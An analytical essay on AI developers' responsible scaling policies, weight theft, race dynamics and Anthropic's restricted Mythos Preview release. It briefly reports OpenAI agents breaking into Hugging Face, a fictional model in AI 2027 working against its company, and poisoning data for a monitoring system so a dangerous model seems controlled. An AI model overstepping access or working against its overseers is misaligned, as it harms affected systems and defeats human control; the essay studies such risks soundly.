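In its original 2023 proposal for safety policies, METR anticipated that careful companies might slow down while careless ones raced ahead. It suggested that a careful company could continue its work in some circumstances, once it had tried everything else, including campaigning for regulation. It would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using this exception and that its work was no longer safe.

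Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, had a much narrower exception. It applied only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic broadened the exception in the second version of the policy. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), trace this history in an assessment of the latest rewrite (Williams and Freund, 2026, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*).

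By version 2.2, a footnote in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer had crossed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own model would then add little to the danger. If it lowered its safeguards, it would also acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own systems, and press the American government to regulate.

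OpenAI put a similar clause in the 2025 revision of its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions are stricter than Anthropic's, but OpenAI's management has the final say on safeguards, according to The Decoder, so the company itself would decide whether it had met them.

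Both companies were evidently thinking of rival developers, but Anthropic's wording could also cover a thief, since someone running a stolen copy of Claude would have a model beyond the threshold and no safeguards. Read literally, the footnote could have let Anthropic lower its safeguards because it had failed to protect its own weights. OpenAI's clause applies only when another developer releases a system, so a government secretly using a stolen model would not trigger it.

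### The 2026 rewrite

Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company explained that the total risk from AI depends on every developer. If one paused while the rest continued, it said, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

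The new policy has one list of what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do, and another of what it thinks the whole industry should do. The first list includes keeping protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for models that could help make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic moved security roughly equal to RAND's SL4 to the second list. It says it will promote the recommendations on that list but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

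The new policy also drops the old one's promise to pause if safeguards were not ready. Anthropic can still pause, as it made clearer in an April update, but it no longer has to. Williams and Freund describe this as a change of starting point. Anthropic used to begin with demanding safeguards, which it could lower if competitors did not adopt similar ones. It now begins with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if others do the same or if it has a clear lead.

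Anthropic's own plan for models that could automate most AI research is to fund ambitious security projects aimed at resisting the best-resourced attackers. It had launched these projects by April. A promise to run research projects is much weaker than a promise to reach a security level, because a company can complete every project and still be open to theft.

To make up for the missing promises, Anthropic publishes more about its risks. It issues a Risk Report every three to six months and a roadmap of public safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments. The reports must openly address marginal risk, the risk a developer adds beyond what other developers' models already pose. If Anthropic justifies going ahead by arguing that it adds little risk to an industry whose overall risk is already high, it must compare itself with its competitors and describe what it has done to encourage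 regulation. If that argument plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company, must approve the report.

Security and openness can conflict even within a company. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy gave full Risk Reports to all staff with ordinary clearance. Since July, Anthropic has instead promised full copies to at least 200 employees, because some of the information is too sensitive to spread through a growing company. Other cleared staff get a version with minimal cuts. Restricting access this way is sensible, but it means fewer people can notice if the public version is misleading.

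In version 2.2, Anthropic also promised procedures and practice exercises for a security incident involving model weights. The current policy contains no such promise. Anthropic may well have these procedures anyway, but outsiders can no longer hold it to them.

### How much security, and against whom

The July update, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), keeps the security recommendations from February. For models that could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, it recommends precautions against opportunistic theft. ASL-3 already goes further. For more dangerous models, those that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons or could automate AI research, the update recommends security near SL4.

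Anthropic's recommendation for automated research suggests a level of security that does not match its goal. It says a developer should show that stealing the weights would not make even teams backed by the most powerful states much more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic suggests this would probably mean security near SL4. But SL4 is not meant to stop leading states' top-priority operations, and a model that could transform AI research would be an obvious target for one.

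Anthropic also says that developers should set their level of security to withstand the strongest plausible attackers not bound by a credible safety regime. Developers inside such a regime need not treat each other as threats to their weights. For example, if the United States and China both enforced the recommendations and Russia did not, American and Chinese developers would plan their security around Russian spies and not around each other's.

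This makes sense because a thief covered by the regime would have to apply the same limits as the original developer. The theft would still hurt the developer commercially, but it would do much less to spread dangerous abilities.

One practical problem with this idea is that Anthropic doesn't define a credible regime. Another is that a member could steal a model and then leave the regime with the copy. Each theft between members would also put the weights in another place, perhaps with weaker security, where an outsider could steal them. No such regime exists now, so under this reasoning developers should still prepare for the leading states.

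### Three promises that depend on competitors

An appendix to the policy describes three situations in which Anthropic would do more than its basic plan. The first two concern "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI research done by AI seems to have doubled the pace of progress and further acceleration looks likely.

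| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | To make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and to delay development and release as needed while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that all competitors with such models, or soon to have them, can make strong arguments that they have contained catastrophic risk | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, as far as it can tell, and to delay as needed until it can |
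| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The first two rows don't cover the situation that worries Anthropic most, in which several companies have equally capable models and at least one of them is careless. Anthropic has not promised to delay in that case. It might still copy a better safeguard from another company, and it says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the appendix does not cover.

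Theft could undermine the first promise, which depends on the security of the model weights. Anthropic commits to delaying only while it thinks it is well ahead, so a rival that stole its best model could end the delay by using it. If Anthropic did not know about the theft, it would keep delaying while the rival moved ahead.

Karnofsky expects little from these promises in either direction. A company rarely knows how safe its competitors' models are, or even how capable the unreleased ones are, so Anthropic might seldom have strong enough evidence to trigger the promises. He says the appendix is meant to signal intentions and that solving the coordination problem would need a different mechanism.

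Anthropic has revised the threshold for highly capable models more than once. In July it added that a model would not meet the second test if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it enough to keep overall progress steady. The company says it wants to catch the start of a runaway acceleration and admits that this has been hard to define. When so much depends on a threshold, it will always be open to dispute if the company bound by it also interprets it.

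### The case for dropping the pause

Karnofsky led the rewrite and had pushed for it for about a year. As an employee he has an interest in defending the company, but he accepts that Anthropic let people believe it had bound itself to pause, and that this was the company's responsibility. He says a voluntary pause was never a main aim when he and METR developed the idea of safety policies. They wanted to make companies work urgently on safeguards, test measures that governments might later require, and build agreement about the risks.

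Weight security is central to Karnofsky's argument. In February, Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that within two years its models would cross thresholds that call for protection against theft by states. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide that protection in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or using the models only in very limited settings. He cited RAND's 2024 conclusion that SL5 was not yet possible. RAND's later design for highly secure data centres doesn't overturn his argument, because it suits those same limited settings, and he considers restricting models to them almost as great a sacrifice as a pause.

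He also doubts that a pause would persuade anyone. Anthropic adopted its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk of its model helping novices make weapons was low. More than nine months later, despite an expensive randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company could spend years unable to prove that its model is either safe or dangerous. If it paused during that time, he thinks, it would look alarmist, and competitors would find it easier to raise money and recruit staff.

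The old rules also gave Anthropic a reason to underestimate its models. Declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced the company to stop, so Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude that it had not. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result. But two weeks before the rewrite, the company ruled that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do all the work of an entry-level researcher, while admitting that such judgements were becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Crossing that threshold would not have required better security, but crossing the next one would have.

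The old policy also led Anthropic to concentrate its security work on protecting weights, especially through egress limits. Karnofsky considers the limits a reasonable bet but worries that the company neglected duller improvements that would protect it from many kinds of attack. His worry gained some support two months later, when contractors reached Mythos Preview through a flaw in a supplier's software without touching the weights.

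### The case against

Many readers had taken the pause as a promise, with good reason. Anthropic described the old policy on its first page as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The exception was in a footnote on page 13, attached to a sentence about how the company changes its policies. One critic on an AI safety forum recalled more than a dozen times when employees had called the policy binding. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specific examples of who promised what, and that his own earlier writing had recommended escape clauses. Both accounts can be true, because the written policy was more conditional than employees' descriptions of it.

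Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the change mainly as a question of trust and asks how far Anthropic broke its promises. A reposted copy of the essay includes a comment by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of AI developers, who said he had never had the "faintest, tiniest credence" in the policy. A reader asked where Yudkowsky had called it empty beforehand.

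Another objection is that a company is careful only as long as it acts carefully. Anthropic argues that careful developers should stay at the frontier so that careless ones don't take over. But if a careful developer drops its limits to keep up, the difference between them shrinks, and so does the benefit of having the careful one in front.

Williams and Freund's first reaction was negative, but they became more positive as they studied the policy. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, so the loss of that promise worried them less than it worried others. They saw three options for the company:

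- It could keep the promise and fall behind.
- It could keep the promise and later use the escape clause, which would encourage it to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small.
- It could drop the promise openly and offer something else in its place.

They preferred the last. They also valued the Risk Reports, particularly because these cover models used only inside the company, and noted that Anthropic had not lowered any existing protection.

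They remain concerned that the many companies that modelled their policies on Anthropic's might now weaken them without becoming more open in return. Anthropic still sets its own goals, assesses its own progress and decides what to leave out of its public reports. They argue that if Anthropic believes only collective action can solve the problem, it should campaign harder for regulation. It could also have made more promises that don't depend on anyone else, such as keeping a minimum number of staff working on its safety goals.

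That last suggestion would work well for security. Anthropic's argument is strongest against an unconditional pause, because the company would lose its position, and weaker against a promise to spend a fixed share of money and staff on protecting weights, which would only slow the company somewhat.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI classes dangerous abilities as High or Critical. Models at the High level need safeguards before release, and those at the Critical level also need them during development. A High rating in biology also triggers security controls. In June 2025, as its models approached that level, OpenAI said it was adding further controls. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document on its legal obligations, but it still bases its handling of the most serious risks on the framework.

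Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale. Its framework of September 2025 assigned level 4, the highest it used, to models that could fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI, according to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*. The company's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), published in April, raised the standard for models that people could misuse to a new "Security Level 2+". This adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups to RAND's level 2, according to the analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Despite its name, the new level therefore covers much the same attackers as RAND's SL3. Anthropic moved in the opposite direction when it decided to exclude insiders with access. The analysis describes Google's higher standard as welcome but finds that the framework still relies on the company's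 own judgement, with little outside accountability.

| Developer | Weight security | If a rival does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 policy | ASL-3, rising to ASL-4 for more dangerous models | May lower its safeguards if the rival poses a serious risk |
| Anthropic, current policy | At least ASL-3 for weapons risks; about SL4 as a recommendation to the industry | Keeps its basic plan, with no promise to pause |
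| OpenAI | Security controls for models rated High in biology | May adjust its requirements, on four conditions |
| Google DeepMind | Level 2+ for misuse; level 4 for fully automated AI research | Warns that some safeguards lose much of their value |

The warning in the last row comes from the 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*. The company wrote that certain safeguards have significantly less social value unless they apply broadly to the most capable models, and that its own adoption of them would protect society effectively "only if all relevant organisations provide similar levels of protection".

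This is true of weight security when several companies have equally capable models, since a thief can choose the least protected. Z.ai did this with distillation, turning to models with weaker safeguards when it could not copy Fable's hacking skills. It is much less true when one company is ahead. If only Google has a model with some dangerous ability, good security at Google keeps that ability scarce, even if competitors protect their weaker models poorly. A leading company therefore has less excuse than its followers for putting off better security until others improve theirs.

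The published policies of the nine other developers on METR's list, like those of the three above, show what each company intended at the time. Whether a company follows its policy becomes clear only when doing so requires a sacrifice.

In August 2026, a month after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI had early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. A year earlier it had still not specified how it would respond to that level, according to the critical commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI tightened network access and permissions across its research systems and paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of post-training, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*. It was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to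 Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level.

In February Karnofsky predicted that no frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of a safety policy. OpenAI later paused without waiting for its competitors to do the same, which is weak evidence against his prediction. The pause affected only one training run, and it followed an embarrassing public incident that might have forced OpenAI to act even without a policy. OpenAI was also trying to contain its own model rather than keep thieves out, although stricter limits on networks and permissions help with both.

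## Whether one careful developer's restraint can hold

A developer that holds back a dangerous model controls only its own copies. One argument concludes that restraint by a single company is therefore pointless:

1. Restraint lowers the risk only while people who accept no limits lack the same ability.
2. A determined thief can give them that ability.
3. A single company cannot stop a determined state from stealing.
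4. Restraint by one company therefore fails.

Each premise is partly true. But theft takes time, so even if all three were entirely true, they would show only that theft shortens the delay restraint can provide, not that restraint fails. A developer that plans to hold a model back for six months and loses it after four has still had four months to test it and help others prepare.

### How far the premises hold

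Restraint can lower the risk even after a theft, because the risk depends on how many people have a dangerous model and who they are. If a developer withholds a model and one government steals it, two organisations have it, whereas publishing it would give it to everyone. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, an essay by a member of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, applies the same reasoning to security, arguing that a company that cannot keep out the strongest states should still keep out everyone else, since those states would also want to keep the model away from terrorists.

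Restraint can also prevent accidents inside the company. When OpenAI paused a training run in August 2026 and tightened its internal controls, much of the benefit did not depend on what anyone else did. The premise that restraint works only while others lack the ability is closest to true for dangers that a single reckless actor with that ability could create, such as an engineered disease.

Stealing a model or research secret gives thieves a new ability only if they have the chips and engineers to use it. A country without a strong AI industry could use a stolen model to carry out an attack but might struggle to build a better model.

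The evidence that a company cannot keep out a determined state is mostly expert opinion, but the experts largely agree. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, reports anonymous polls of security professionals at AI security workshops. The polls showed a strong consensus that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030, and a consensus that companies would probably need government help to reach SL5. Respondents also thought it plausible that a spy or a coerced employee would remain among 200 closely watched staff. People who attend such workshops may worry about theft more than other specialists do, but AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) also concludes that keeping weights from foreign adversaries would take unprecedented security.

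The risk to an AI company depends heavily on how much priority states give to stealing from it. RAND expects even the most capable states to run only a handful of top-priority operations a year, and they also have military and political targets to choose from. A company that could not withstand such an operation might therefore go several years without facing one. But a developer would become a higher priority if it built a model that could transform AI research or warfare.

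### How much time theft leaves

A simple calculation shows how much time restraint might still buy. Suppose a developer is L months ahead of its nearest rival and wants to spend that lead on safety work. Thieves have the same chance of success in every month, set by a rate h. The probability that nobody has stolen the model after t months is then e^(−ht), where e is about 2.718. Adding up that probability over the whole lead gives the number of months the developer can expect to use:

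expected usable lead = (1 − e^(−hL)) ÷ h

With a lead of six months, the results are:

| Monthly rate of theft (h) | Chance of a theft within six months | Expected usable lead | Average time theft saves the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 11% | 5.7 months | 0.3 months |
| 0.1 | 45% | 4.5 months | 1.5 months |
| 0.5 | 95% | 1.9 months | 4.1 months |

When h is small, it nearly equals the monthly chance of theft, so 0.02 means about 2% a month. A rate of 0.5 means about 39%.

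Poor security also limits the value of a longer lead. The expected usable lead cannot exceed 1 ÷ h, which is two months when h is 0.5 per month. At that rate, doubling the lead from six months to twelve would add only about three days. Keeping the six-month lead but cutting the rate to 0.1 would add 2.6 months.

Nobody knows the real rate, but Dean's definition of a security level gives a reference point. A company has reached a level if it has a 95% chance of defeating a matching attacker who tries to steal the weights in under two months. If an attacker of that class kept trying, h would be about 0.026, and the developer could expect to use 5.6 of its six months. A company facing attackers above its level could expect to use less of that time. The December reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, which is two levels below the one meant to withstand top-priority state operations.

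The formula assumes that the thief can use the model at once and that the theft ends the lead. Both assumptions make theft look worse than it might be. If the thief instead needs two months to get the model running and put it to work, the developer could expect to use 3.7 months of its lead at a rate of 0.5. A thief with few chips might take much longer to catch up, or never do so.

Other simplifications make the developer's prospects look better than they are. The rate probably rises once a state learns what a model can do, and an average doesn't show how badly things can go. At a rate of 0.1, the developer has a 55% chance of keeping all six months. If a safety project takes six months and is useless until finished, that 55% matters more than the average of 4.5 months.

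Better security can also slow the safety research that the lead is meant to allow. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* points out that much of this research currently consists of experiments on the most capable models available, and that strict access rules would obstruct them. Suppose a company adopts security measures that slow its safety research by a quarter. If the measures cut the rate from 0.5 to 0.1, the company gets 3.4 months' worth of research instead of 1.9. If they cut it from 0.1 to 0.02, the company gets 4.2 months' worth instead of 4.5. Strict security may still be worthwhile in the second case, because this comparison leaves out the harm a thief could do.

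### Why a thin lead discourages caution

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the *Lock Down the Labs* chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024) that weak security would lose America its lead, and with it the time to make advanced AI safe. In his view, a lead of one to two years would give developers a reasonable margin for safety work, while a lead of one to two months would leave them "no room at all to get safety right".

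His worst case is the theft of a model that can do AI research by itself, just before such models start to speed up their own development. China could use the copy to automate its own research, and might skip precautions to get ahead. The American developer would then feel forced to skip them too.

A company that reached that point without adequate security could either press ahead and in effect hand its rival the model, or wait for better security and risk losing its lead. Aschenbrenner wanted companies to start improving security years earlier to avoid this dilemma. He accepted that security might slow research by 10%, but thought America would be better off keeping 90% of its progress as an advantage than losing all of it to theft. He also warned against fatalism, arguing that China had not yet committed its most extreme efforts to stealing AI, so companies only had to improve faster than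 the threat grew.

Events have partly undercut Aschenbrenner's view of how large the American lead could be. He expected American companies to be years ahead if they protected their secrets, and predicted that without better security they would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. By December 2026 the best Chinese open-weight model was only about three months behind the best public American models on Raschka's measure, although private tests suggest a wider gap. Distillation, published work and their own ideas helped Chinese companies catch up, and stolen research may have helped too. Security protects against only some of these, so even perfect security might not have kept American companies years ahead.

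*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a detailed fictional forecast, describes a similar theft. In January 2027 an imaginary American company, OpenBrain, decides not to release a model called Agent-2, partly because of its dangers and partly to concentrate on using it for research. China steals the weights the next month. China's leading developer is about six months behind OpenBrain before the theft and two months behind by August, though a shortage of chips still holds it to about half OpenBrain's pace.

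The theft never puts China ahead, but it changes what the Americans are willing to do. When OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that a later model is working against the company, the team asks to stop using that model. Others object that the Chinese are only two months behind and that a unilateral pause could give them the lead. AI 2027 has two endings, one in which the company slows down and one in which it races on.

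The scenario is fiction, so it cannot show that a theft will happen or how much it would help the thief. The writers drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, but they also chose the plot, and they have since moved their forecasts later. The scenario is useful because it shows how a theft could defeat restraint even if the thief's model is no better than the developer's. The developer need only believe that its remaining lead is too short to let it slow down. Because the outcome depends on that belief, governments and company leaders have some choice, and they could still use a two-month lead to slow down.

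### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled this pressure as a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working well and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

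All the teams mind losing to the same degree, known as their enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team is as happy with a rival's success as with its own, while at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team picks the safety level that serves it best given what the others are doing. With a maximum capability of 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
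|---|---|---|---|
| Two, with enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two, with enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five, with enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge makes these races more dangerous because a team takes more risks when it learns that it is weak or that a rival is close. When all teams have full information, the leader's safety level equals its lead in capability divided by the enmity between teams, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.6, the leader accepts a 40% chance of disaster. If a theft halves that lead to 0.3, the leader accepts a 70% chance.

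Armstrong and colleagues did not include theft in their model, but it would probably change several of the model's factors in ways that increase the danger. A theft narrows the lead, shows the thief how capable the leader is, and could bring in a competitor that had been too far behind. If the leader discovers the theft, it will probably become more hostile. If it doesn't, it might remain as careful as before, but only because it doesn't know it is about to be overtaken.

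Secrecy is not always safer, however. In the model, when enmity is low and capability gives little advantage, teams sometimes take fewer risks if they know about each other than if each knows only about itself. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can hinder the trust needed for an agreement. The race they model has a single winner and a single decision about safety, whereas real companies release many AI models and can change course.

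In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, reasoned that every competing company may prefer that all of them invest in safety, while each fears being the only one to do so. Whether a company cooperates depends on how likely it thinks the others are to cooperate, and on what it expects to gain or lose in each case.

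Suppose a company values the outcome at 10 if both it and its rival are careful, 8 if only the rival is careful, 4 if neither is, and 2 if only the company is. It will be careful if it is more than 50% sure its rival will be too. Now suppose a careless rival can steal from a careful company, which lowers the value of being the only careful one from 2 to 0. The company now needs to be more than 67% sure its rival will be careful. If the company could also gain by stealing from a careful rival, raising the 8 to 9, it would need to be more than 80% sure.

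Good security therefore helps companies cooperate, because a company loses less if its partner cheats. But it can also make cooperation harder, because Askell and colleagues stress that companies build trust by showing each other what they intend and what they are doing, which is difficult if the details are secret. One solution is inspection by an industry body. American nuclear power companies have one that visits their plants and spreads good practice. Askell and colleagues describe it as more successful than a similar scheme among chemical companies. It may work better because a government regulator can back it with penalties.

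They also assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, though they acknowledge that followers sometimes do better by copying the leader's research and avoiding its mistakes. If distillation and theft make following cheap, companies may have less reason to cut corners to be first, and less reason to pay for frontier research at all.

### Theft as a reason not to build

The expectation of theft can justify waiting, though people who expect theft often conclude that their own side must move faster. If a rival can get a dangerous model soon only by stealing it, a developer that builds the model without being able to guard it is supplying the rival. In the calculation above, a rival that needed six months to build its own model would have a stolen one after an average of 1.9 months at a rate of 0.5. Racing to build a better model would not help if the rival could steal that one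 too.

*Implications of the AI Security Gap* argues that unless companies expect the government to take over or close their most advanced work, they should consider that failing to prevent theft or sabotage could do more harm than their models do good. Sabotage may be easier than theft, because limits on outgoing data can stop someone from removing terabytes of weights, but training requires a company to bring in large amounts of outside data. An adversary could, for example, corrupt the data used to train a monitoring system, leaving the company with a dangerous model that it believed was under control.

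The case for not building is strongest when one developer is clearly ahead, since otherwise a thief can steal from another company. It also depends on how soon a rival would succeed without stealing. The same essay estimates that if advanced AI arrives soon, other Western groups and perhaps Chinese ones would build it within a year of the first developer, even without stealing from it. On that estimate, a company that declined to build would delay the danger by at most about a year, unless governments used that time to stop everyone else.

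Aschenbrenner and the essay agree about the state of security, but they have a practical disagreement about what a rival would do while an American company waited. Aschenbrenner fears that China could build far more computing power and pull ahead. If he is right, a long wait would lose the lead as surely as a theft would. But waiting would also slow the rival if it depends heavily on American models. The Chinese campaigns to distill Claude suggest some dependence, but they don't show that Chinese progress would stop without Claude.

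A company can also limit how much a thief could gain without stopping all research. For example, it could postpone training a model for automated AI research until it has secure facilities, and keep working on less dangerous models in the meantime. It would lose part of its lead, but it would not create the model thieves would most want before it could protect that model.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

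On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it publicly, in the best-documented recent attempt to hold back a frontier model. It gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. According to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*, Anthropic engineers with no security training had asked the model to find serious flaws overnight and had working attacks by morning.

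The restriction did not keep the model's existence secret for long. In late March, before the announcement, security researchers found nearly 3,000 unpublished Anthropic files on an unsecured system, including a draft description of the model. A competitor that read the news coverage would have learned that such a model was possible, but not how to build one. Unauthorised contractors also used the model for about two weeks in April.

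Willison (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* that the restriction sounded necessary to give the software industry time to prepare. The industry used that time. Anthropic's May 22 update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

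Progress was slower in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 such projects. Its figures for severe flaws show how few had reached the last stage by then:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview rated them high or critical | 6,202 |
| Security specialists had checked them | 1,752 |
| Specialists confirmed that they were real | 1,587 |
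| Specialists confirmed that they were high or critical | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had reported them to maintainers as high or critical | 530 |
| Maintainers had fixed them | 75 |

Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws of all severities across 281 projects and knew of 97 fixes, according to figures that Openwall (2026) quoted from the company's dashboard. Anthropic said that the usual 90-day period for fixing flaws had barely begun and that it was probably missing some fixes. But it also described a shortage of people, and some maintainers were so busy that they asked the company to report flaws more slowly.

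Restricting access to the model for a month therefore helps less than a month of repairing flaws. Defenders benefit from the discovery of a flaw only after someone fixes it and users install the update, whereas a thief could exploit it immediately. When Anthropic announced the model, over 99% of the flaws it had found were still open, so a theft that week would have done far more damage than one in August. The unpublished reports were also worth stealing, because an attacker could use them without having the model or any chips.

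The strictest form of the restriction on public access lasted about nine weeks. According to mythos.one, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the more heavily filtered version of Mythos 5, on June 9. Eighteen days earlier, Anthropic had written that no company had safeguards strong enough for models of this class. Its safeguards may have improved quickly, and Z.ai later tried and failed to copy Fable's hacking skills, which suggests that they had some effect. But outsiders could not judge whether the safeguards were ready on the day of release.

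Open-weight models with similar hacking ability arrived after about five months. Anthropic staff had expected this to take six to 18 months, according to one security executive quoted in *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* (Nolan, 2026).

### Whether smaller models could already do it

Some critics thought there was nothing to restrict. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort reported that small, cheap open-weight models recovered much of Mythos Preview's analysis of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. Fort, the founder of AISLE, which sells AI security work, argued that the expertise built into the system around a model matters more than the model.

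The small models had a much easier task than Mythos Preview. According to *Are Mythos’ Cyber Capabilities Overstated?*, the researchers gave them the relevant pieces of code, a description of the kind of flaw to look for, and hints. Mythos Preview had searched whole codebases by itself. Spencer Whitman of the security company Gray Swan told Nolan that the hard part is finding a weak point among millions of lines of code and proving that an attack on it works. A small model doesn't show that it can do this by recognising a flaw that someone has pointed out.

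Fort has stronger evidence from AISLE's full system, which he says in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* found three more flaws in the FreeBSD operating system after Anthropic had finished scanning it. This shows that Mythos Preview missed things and that skilled people with good tools could compete with it on some targets, but not that unskilled people could. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* notes that neither of two attempts to reproduce the results disputed the model's overall performance.

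The restriction therefore probably did little to stop expert attackers, who could build a similar system around weaker models. It did more to slow people without that expertise, and it made large-scale searching harder for everyone outside the chosen group. If someone had stolen the model, whoever received the copy would have escaped both effects, but everyone else would still have had to wait. The restriction gave defenders several useful months, although they could not repair software fast enough to make full use of them.

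### Secrecy and private power

Restricting a model also makes its developer harder to check. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws had been fixed, found something "fishy" about the data, and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust without releasing details. VulnCheck's *Anthropic Glasswing Receipts* later compared the company's public records and found 421 fixed flaws on the dashboard but only 202 in the detailed list. Anthropic had reported fewer than 10% of its findings to maintainers.

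The mismatch may have an innocent cause, such as records updated at different times. But the restriction's main justification is that defenders are using the time well, and the number of fixes is the best measure of that. Although Anthropic has good reason to hide how an unrepaired flaw works, it has much less reason to publish totals that don't match.

Secrecy also gives one company a lot of power. Anthropic chose who could use the model, ran much of the search for flaws and coordinated the disclosures. Its launch partners were mostly large companies and did not include its rival OpenAI. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Nolan he was most struck by the public's reliance on a few private actors who are not accountable to it. Some open-source developers argued that Anthropic should release the model so that every defender could use it.

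Wider release would help defenders who were not on the list, but it would also help attackers, who don't have to wait for volunteers to write fixes. Because fixes were arriving slowly, restricting the model at first was the better choice. That doesn't mean the company should have decided everything alone. An outside body could choose the users and check the figures without getting a copy of the weights. Anthropic has suggested that an independent organisation might eventually run such work. Digital Watch points out that in April no law required the company even to notify a government, although Anthropic did brief several agencies.

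Releasing a model can add to the danger even if a state is going to steal it anyway. The state may use its secret copy on a few targets and guard it from everyone else, whereas a model that anyone can buy or download also reaches criminals who could never have stolen it. A company that ignores this difference could use the expectation of theft to excuse almost any release.

The excuse also rewards poor security, because a company that spent too little on protecting its weights could cite the resulting risk of theft as a reason to drop its other limits. A theft that might happen in a year is a poor reason to release a model today, since defenders could use that year to prepare. To justify a release on these grounds, a company would need evidence that the people it most wants to exclude will soon have the ability anyway, and that it could not have prevented this at a reasonable cost. It should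 also let someone without a financial interest in the release judge that evidence.

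## What governments can add to a company's own security

A company trying to keep its models from a foreign intelligence agency lacks several capabilities that it cannot buy. It has no agents abroad who might learn that one of its engineers has taken a bribe, few ways to check what job applicants say about their foreign contacts, and no power to arrest or sanction anyone. CSET's *Beyond Corporate Promises* argues that the American government should therefore share its intelligence and cybersecurity expertise with AI companies.

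Companies also have too little incentive to spend on security. IFP (2025) told the American government that the industry's underinvestment in security against states is a market failure. Suppose, for illustration, that a measure costs $200 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a theft by five percentage points. If a theft would cost the company $1 billion and everyone else $10 billion, the measure saves the company $50 million a year on average and society as a whole $550 million. The company would turn it down, even though it saves society more than it costs.

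### Shared intelligence and vetting

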